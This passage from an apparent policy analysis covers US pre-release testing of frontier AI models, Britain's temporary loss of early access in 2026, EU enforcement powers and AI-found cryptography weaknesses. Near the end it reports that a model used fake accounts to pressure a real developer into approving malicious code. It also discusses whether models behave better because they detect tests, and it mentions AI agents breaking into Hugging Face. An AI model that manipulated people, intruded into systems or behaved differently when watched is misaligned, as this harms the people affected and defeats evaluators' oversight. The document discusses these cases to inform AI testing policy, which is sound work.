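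The centres have the secure buildings and technical staff that the work requires. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but those relationships also limit their independence from the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a centre that the department funds might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is badly designed.

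Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist. The time could be the bigger problem. If an assessor needed ten of the 30 days, the agencies would have only 20 for their own tests, unless the assessor and the agencies worked in parallel. Extending the period to 40 days would make hospitals and banks wait longer to use the model for defence.

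The centres could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark instead of each model. Between releases, they could check whether the tasks measure real hacking ability, whether the model gets enough attempts, and whether the same model gets the same result twice. This would deal with Liu's complaint that nobody checks the standard, though it wouldn't catch every mistake the NSA makes about a particular model.

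The second remedy is for NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An organisation might qualify by running an electricity grid, for instance, or by maintaining software that millions of people use. Publishing the criteria would reveal little, because the list of partners could stay private. That list would be useful to an attacker looking for a way to steal an unreleased model. Officials would have less freedom to choose partners, and would have to deal with applications from organisations that met the criteria but whose security they didn't trust.

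Foreign governments would gain more from the published criteria than from the assessors, because a cleared American laboratory can't tell an ally what is in a classified test. An ally could at least learn from a list of qualifying functions whether its own grid operators and cyber defenders were eligible, or whether officials had limited the programme to Americans.

### Proposals in Congress

Several senators wrote to the administration in August with questions about the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Mitchell it was "disappointing" that the White House had chosen to block its release. Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any use of that power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. He described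 two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. The Senate Commerce Committee also planned to consider legislation on frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role in law and give CAISI the lead in evaluating models. This would separate evaluation from the NSA more fully than Liu's plan. Putting a civilian body that already works with UK AISI in charge might also make it easier to cooperate with allies. But CAISI would still need the NSA for secret questions, and the law would change little unless CAISI also got far more money than it had in 2026.

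Congress had some influence over GOLD EAGLE, because companies that share information about software flaws rely on legal protections in a 2015 law. These protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had said that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend them to 11 December, and the House included a ten-year extension in its defence bill. Congress had no similar influence over the testing framework, which has no deadline and no law of its own to renew.

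### The September order and the industry accord

The administration added an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and in October its AI task force demanded reports of AI incidents. These reports describe what a model has already done, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Testers can use them to decide what to look for next, but the reports don't give them a model to examine.

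The accord's effect on testing is harder to judge. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the administration's "SI Force" (SI is Trump's term for AI). In December he said that frontier companies had committed in the accord to act responsibly and in the best interest of "the American people and the world", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). His statement is too general to show whether a company now has to submit its models, how early, or to which agency. In referring to the world's interests, Clayton did not promise other governments access to a model or its test results.

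### What the models found in cryptography

By December developers were also telling the US government what their models had discovered. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models over the preceding months. The mathematics itself is at fault, so the weaknesses existed long before any model found them.

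The companies promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, then consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for the move to post-quantum cryptography to speed up immediately. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of the systems now in use. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

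The public warnings were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic had announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the companies later said this research was unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported to the government. The NSA called for urgent action on the same day that it, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week. Caputo and colleagues describe the statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid another chaotic round of warnings.

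This case differs from the tests that the framework was meant to organise. The companies' own researchers made the discoveries, and neither the joint statement nor the Axios report mentions the framework or a classified government test. What they found also works without the models, so keeping a dangerous model off the market would not stop anyone else from finding and using the same mathematical weakness. The companies made this point, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs", and brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

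The companies had good reason to tell a government first, because if they had published the weaknesses at once, attackers could have started work before anyone had replaced the affected systems. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. But the government they told includes the NSA, whose intelligence work could benefit from a weakness in widely used cryptography for as long as other countries don't know about it. There is no public evidence that the NSA used these weaknesses in that way, and it has called for the affected systems to be replaced, which would limit how long it could do so.

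Other governments protect their own secrets with much of the same cryptography. The joint statement mentions reports only to the US government, and neither it nor the Axios account mentions anyone telling a foreign government before the public announcement. The NSA could still have warned close allies privately through its intelligence partnerships. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so it is impossible to say whether the US government learned of them days or months before other governments did.

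## Britain loses and regains early access, September to November 2026

The framework that US officials completed in August 2026 left open whether foreign governments could have access to new American models before release. Britain had the best chance of any ally, because it has its own nuclear secrets, a testing body with nearly three years' experience, and working relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI. But in September it lost early access. By 11 October the US government had reportedly relented, and members of Parliament were asking whether British law should have given the country a firmer claim to early access.

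### What Britain had before September

No law entitles UK AISI to access a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute has relied on developers' goodwill since it opened in November 2023, and that only legislation could change this. They credit the institute's pre-release tests, which developers allowed voluntarily, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

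| Model or safeguard | When UK AISI tested it | What it had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release in October 2024 | Joint tests with the US institute of biological, cyber and software skills, and of safeguards |
| OpenAI's o1 | Before release in late 2024 | Joint tests with the US institute |
| Anthropic's filters, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2025, before and after release | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents and live filter scores |
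| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | From May 2025 | Unreleased prototypes, a reduced-safeguard model and internal policies |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Enough access to attack its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | The version with fewer safeguards |

Because the tests of 2024 were joint, neither government seems to have had much of a head start.

Much less is publicly known about how long the institute kept each model. The Fable 5 tests showed that a few days can be enough to find weak safeguards. Measuring how much a model would help someone plan a bioweapon takes longer, because testers have to recruit people and give them time to work with the model.

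### A model for American organisations only

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two are versions of one model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic provides it directly only to users it has vetted. The launch announcement limited access to Mythos 5.1 further, to "a set of U.S. organizations".

Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

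British testers could still study the same underlying model through Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but its filters would have hidden part of the model's hacking ability, where a second look mattered most. Anthropic wrote that the pair had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of anything it had released. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of its higher danger level for chemical and biological weapons. A second government's opinion would have been useful on both points. The evaluator METR tested the model, but the card's summary cites its findings on automated AI research, a different risk.

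Accounts differ on who made the decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit the model, which makes it sound like the company's own choice. A month later, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models with the British, which prompted Anthropic's restriction. The announcement said Anthropic was working with the US government to bring in more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible", which suggests officials already had some say over which partners got access. Anthropic also had good reason to cooperate after an export letter in June made it lose its foreign customers for its two best models.

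### The request of 24 September

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Because the confirmation came from the affected government, the request is better supported than most of what is known about the August framework. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply.

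The request came from the National Cyber Director's office, which doesn't issue export licences, so a company that refused would not obviously have broken any law. But the Commerce Department had shown in June what it could do to a developer, and one of its officials had pointed this out to Congress in July. Without the text of the request, outsiders can't tell whether it had an end date or covered other countries' testers too.

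A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, a reason Reuters repeated in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also gave the explanation "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

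That last claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that British testers examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 alongside the Americans before either model was released. The official may have meant that US agencies always start first, or may have been describing a policy only a few months old. Either way, the British had not been denied access to an Anthropic model before.

The security argument is more serious. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could find thousands in government networks, and each additional organisation that has the model increases the risk that it, or a list of the flaws it has found, will leak. The government's head start under Executive Order 14409 is based on the same reasoning.

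This argument is weaker as a reason to exclude UK AISI in particular. British hospitals and ministries run much of the same commercial software as American ones, so a delay meant to protect American systems leaves British ones exposed for longer. If the fear is theft, the developers' own security may be the bigger problem. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

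Some reports tied the request to particular models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, named Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The companies had released all three models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If Kelly is right about the models, UK AISI had already missed its chance to test them before release, but it could have started testing the public versions immediately.

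The institute's public response was muted. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had lacked access to Anthropic's model, Stan reported. The institute depends on goodwill, so it had little to gain from a public quarrel with the companies or the US government.

### How "US first" can become "US only"

The official's explanation could mean that allies must wait until the US has tested a model, or until it has secured its own systems. Testing might take a few weeks, but securing American systems could take years, because agencies have to find and repair flaws across old networks. An ally waiting that long might never see a model before the public does.

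Even the first condition could leave Britain with no early access. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model, gives it to the US government on 14 September, to trusted partners on 14 October and to the public on 25 November. UK AISI's early access depends on when it may start testing and whether there is a partner stage.

| When UK AISI may start | Release plan | Time before public release |
| --- | --- | --- |
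| Alongside US testers, on 14 September | Partners first, public on 25 November | 72 days |
| After US tests, on 14 October | Partners first, public on 25 November | 42 days |
| After US tests, on 14 October | Everyone on 14 October | None |
| After US systems are secure | Either | Unknown, possibly none |

In the second row, Britain would lose 30 days but still have six weeks, which is probably longer than it had with some earlier models. In the third, it would lose all early access even though no American official had decided to exclude it. This case is quite plausible because a developer that follows the official advice to submit nearly finished models leaves almost no time between the end of the US review and the launch.

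A company could avoid this by giving both governments the model on the same day, as seems to have happened in 2024, but the September request ruled that out.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to Reuters' summary, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher, writing about the same story, says the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

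The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request because it comes from one newspaper's reporting, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November as though access had returned, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that it had.

The 17-day figure for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The restriction itself could have started earlier and ended on a different date. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 under the same policy, at least 40 days passed between the model's system card and the reported change.

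As Reuters words it, developers may share a model with the British but don't have to, and these reports contain no guarantee that UK AISI will get as many days as its American counterparts. The administration could also repeat its request before the next launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship models released in November, are a better test of the reversal than anything officials told reporters in October. If UK AISI had them before launch, with reduced safeguards and enough time to test them, then Britain recovered what it had lost. Neither the October reports nor Anthropic's letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December shows whether it did. Anthropic wrote that it greatly valued its work with the institute "on the safety and security of our models", but it could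 have written that even if the institute were testing only models already on sale.

### The debate in Parliament

Doubts about voluntary access predated the September request. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September, in reply to a different committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico published its story the next day.

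The British government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

Byrne's committee took evidence on 13 October, two days after the reported reversal. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including how they work with UK AISI, then heard from the institute.

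The result was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praises UK AISI's work but says the institute isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

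Two of the other gaps matter almost as much for testing. Britain has no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and ministers cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment. If the government had a right of access but no power to act on the results, it could learn that a model was dangerous, but the developer would still decide whether to deploy it. A power to halt deployment without access would be worse, because ministers would have to rely on press reports or the developer's own documents when using it.

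Byrne's parliamentary committee soon ran into the verification problem on a small scale. METR, a private American evaluator, had studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company had redacted parts of the published version. The committee asked for the redacted material, which METR had seen. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

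### The institute's letter and the government's answer

UK AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. The next day, he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They stressed that they were highly uncertain about this.

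The warning strengthens the case for early access, though the passages Burnham read out don't mention early access. If each model helps to build the next, a tester who sees only released products will fall further behind what is happening inside the companies. A law that covers models only at release would fall behind in the same way.

Burnham replied with four principles: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should be used for good. He suggested that the experts might be embedded inside the companies. They would learn much more that way than from a few days with a finished model, but the companies would have to agree.

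The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It proposes no power to demand access to their models. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact".

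Money was less of a problem. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This can pay for more testers and computers, but UK AISI was already well funded when Anthropic left it out.

Governments usually take about two months to answer a select committee's report, so ministers might still say more about statutory access after the statement of 30 November. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed much of what his committee had written. But the committee had pointed out that the government lacked a legal power to obtain access to models, and the Prime Minister had responded only with a request.

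### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which Britain lacks. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Act presumes that a model could pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

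The Commission can request access to a model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

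On paper, the Commission's power under Article 92 is far stronger than Britain's position. But the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to use Article 92 to get the early access that UK AISI had through goodwill. The Commission must also give reasons for each request and set a deadline, which suits an investigation of a product already on sale better than a test in the fortnight before a launch.

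Anthropic could argue that it never put Mythos 5.1 on the EU market, because it offered the model only to American organisations. The Commission could reply that the Act regulates models, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, and that anyone selling Fable 5.1 in Europe must let officials examine it without its filters. The Commission's reading seems better, because the law is meant to deal with what a model can do, but Anthropic would have a reasonable case for resisting it in court.

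### Whether a law helps when the model is abroad

The Commons committee acknowledged the main difficulty, which is jurisdiction. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and a British law can't give inspectors the right to enter data centres in those countries.

Britain can set conditions for doing business there. Parliament could, for example, forbid a developer from selling a frontier model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it for 30 days. A company that wanted British customers would have to supply the model or delay its British launch. The strength of this threat depends on how valuable the British market is to the developer. The rule would also hurt British firms, which would get new models later than their American competitors. It would not have helped UK AISI get Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to British customers.

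Whether such a law would have changed anything in September depends on what was keeping the model from the British.

- If the developer was reluctant, a legal duty would probably have worked. Refusal would have carried a penalty, and a company that already gives American testers a model would find it hard to say that supplying one is impractical.
- If the developer was willing but the White House had asked it to wait, a duty would have helped somewhat. The company could have told American officials that British law left it no choice. It would still have had to decide which government it was more afraid to annoy.
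- If the Commerce Department had formally required an export licence, British law would have been of little use. The company would have faced criminal penalties at home for obeying it.

September looks most like the second case, and the June export letter was the third. A British access law would therefore have been most useful against the mildest form of American pressure, and might have encouraged Washington to use a harsher one.

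Google DeepMind is a partial exception. It belongs to an American company but has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, so British courts have jurisdiction over people who build its models. Britain could enforce an access law more easily against it than against Anthropic or OpenAI, but the law would also give Google a reason to keep its most sensitive work in California.

Britain regained access in October without a statute, apparently because a minister lobbied for it in private. This suggests that diplomacy can work, and a law could make it harder if Washington took the law as an attack on American companies. But access won by lobbying lasts only as long as the people who granted it want it to. A treaty would last longer than a private arrangement or a statute. The 1958 agreement on atomic secrets has survived many changes of government in both countries, but it doesn't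 cover commercial models. The committee seems to have recognised that national measures have limits, since it published a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention alongside its report.

Britain could also make itself harder to leave out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to rely less on pre-release tests and more on work that others need, such as setting requirements for British firms that evaluate AI and developing ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. They argue that Britain could act as an honest broker because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. Burnham also said that he was opening up the institute's expertise to other countries. These steps would give the US government more to lose by shutting the institute out, though they wouldn't themselves give Britain access to unreleased models.

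### What the United States loses

When Britain loses early access, the most direct loss is a second opinion on how models behave. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had become better at recognising a test.

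The US government would want to know which explanation is right. If training made the difference, the problem is shrinking. If the models have learned to spot evaluations, good results, including those from American evaluations, are weak evidence of how the models will behave in ordinary use. A developer has an interest in the first explanation, so testers who don't work for the developer are helpful.

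With early access to a model, British testers could find serious flaws that American testers miss, while there is still time to fix them before release. Suppose each team misses one serious flaw in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss a given flaw only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In practice their mistakes will overlap, because the teams share methods and swap results. If the British caught only half of what the Americans missed, 10% of serious flaws would still get through, half as many as with American testing alone. The rates in this example are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones.

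British testers can provide a second check on a developer's claims and CAISI's unclassified findings, but they can't check the NSA's secret benchmark unless the NSA shows it to them. If the two governments wanted it to, a cleared British team might be among the few outside groups able to find mistakes in the benchmark.

The United States also benefits from British capacity. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, and American evaluators use the institute's testing software, Inspect, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Inspect is open source, so the United States could keep using it after a falling-out, but would have a harder time replacing the people who write it and who know from recent experience how American models fail.

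There is still a reasonable case for letting American agencies start first. Each additional tester could be the source of a leak, and a short delay does the US government little harm if the British can begin before the public release. The case is much weaker when the delay lasts until launch, because the Americans then lose a second check while the developer could still fix any problems the British found.

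Britain's need for early access was also growing. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. His office said that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was probably carried out with AI tools, though the investigation wasn't finished. A government facing such attacks will want to know what the next model can do before attackers have it. If American companies can't show it that model early, it has more reason to pay for models that Washington can't withhold.
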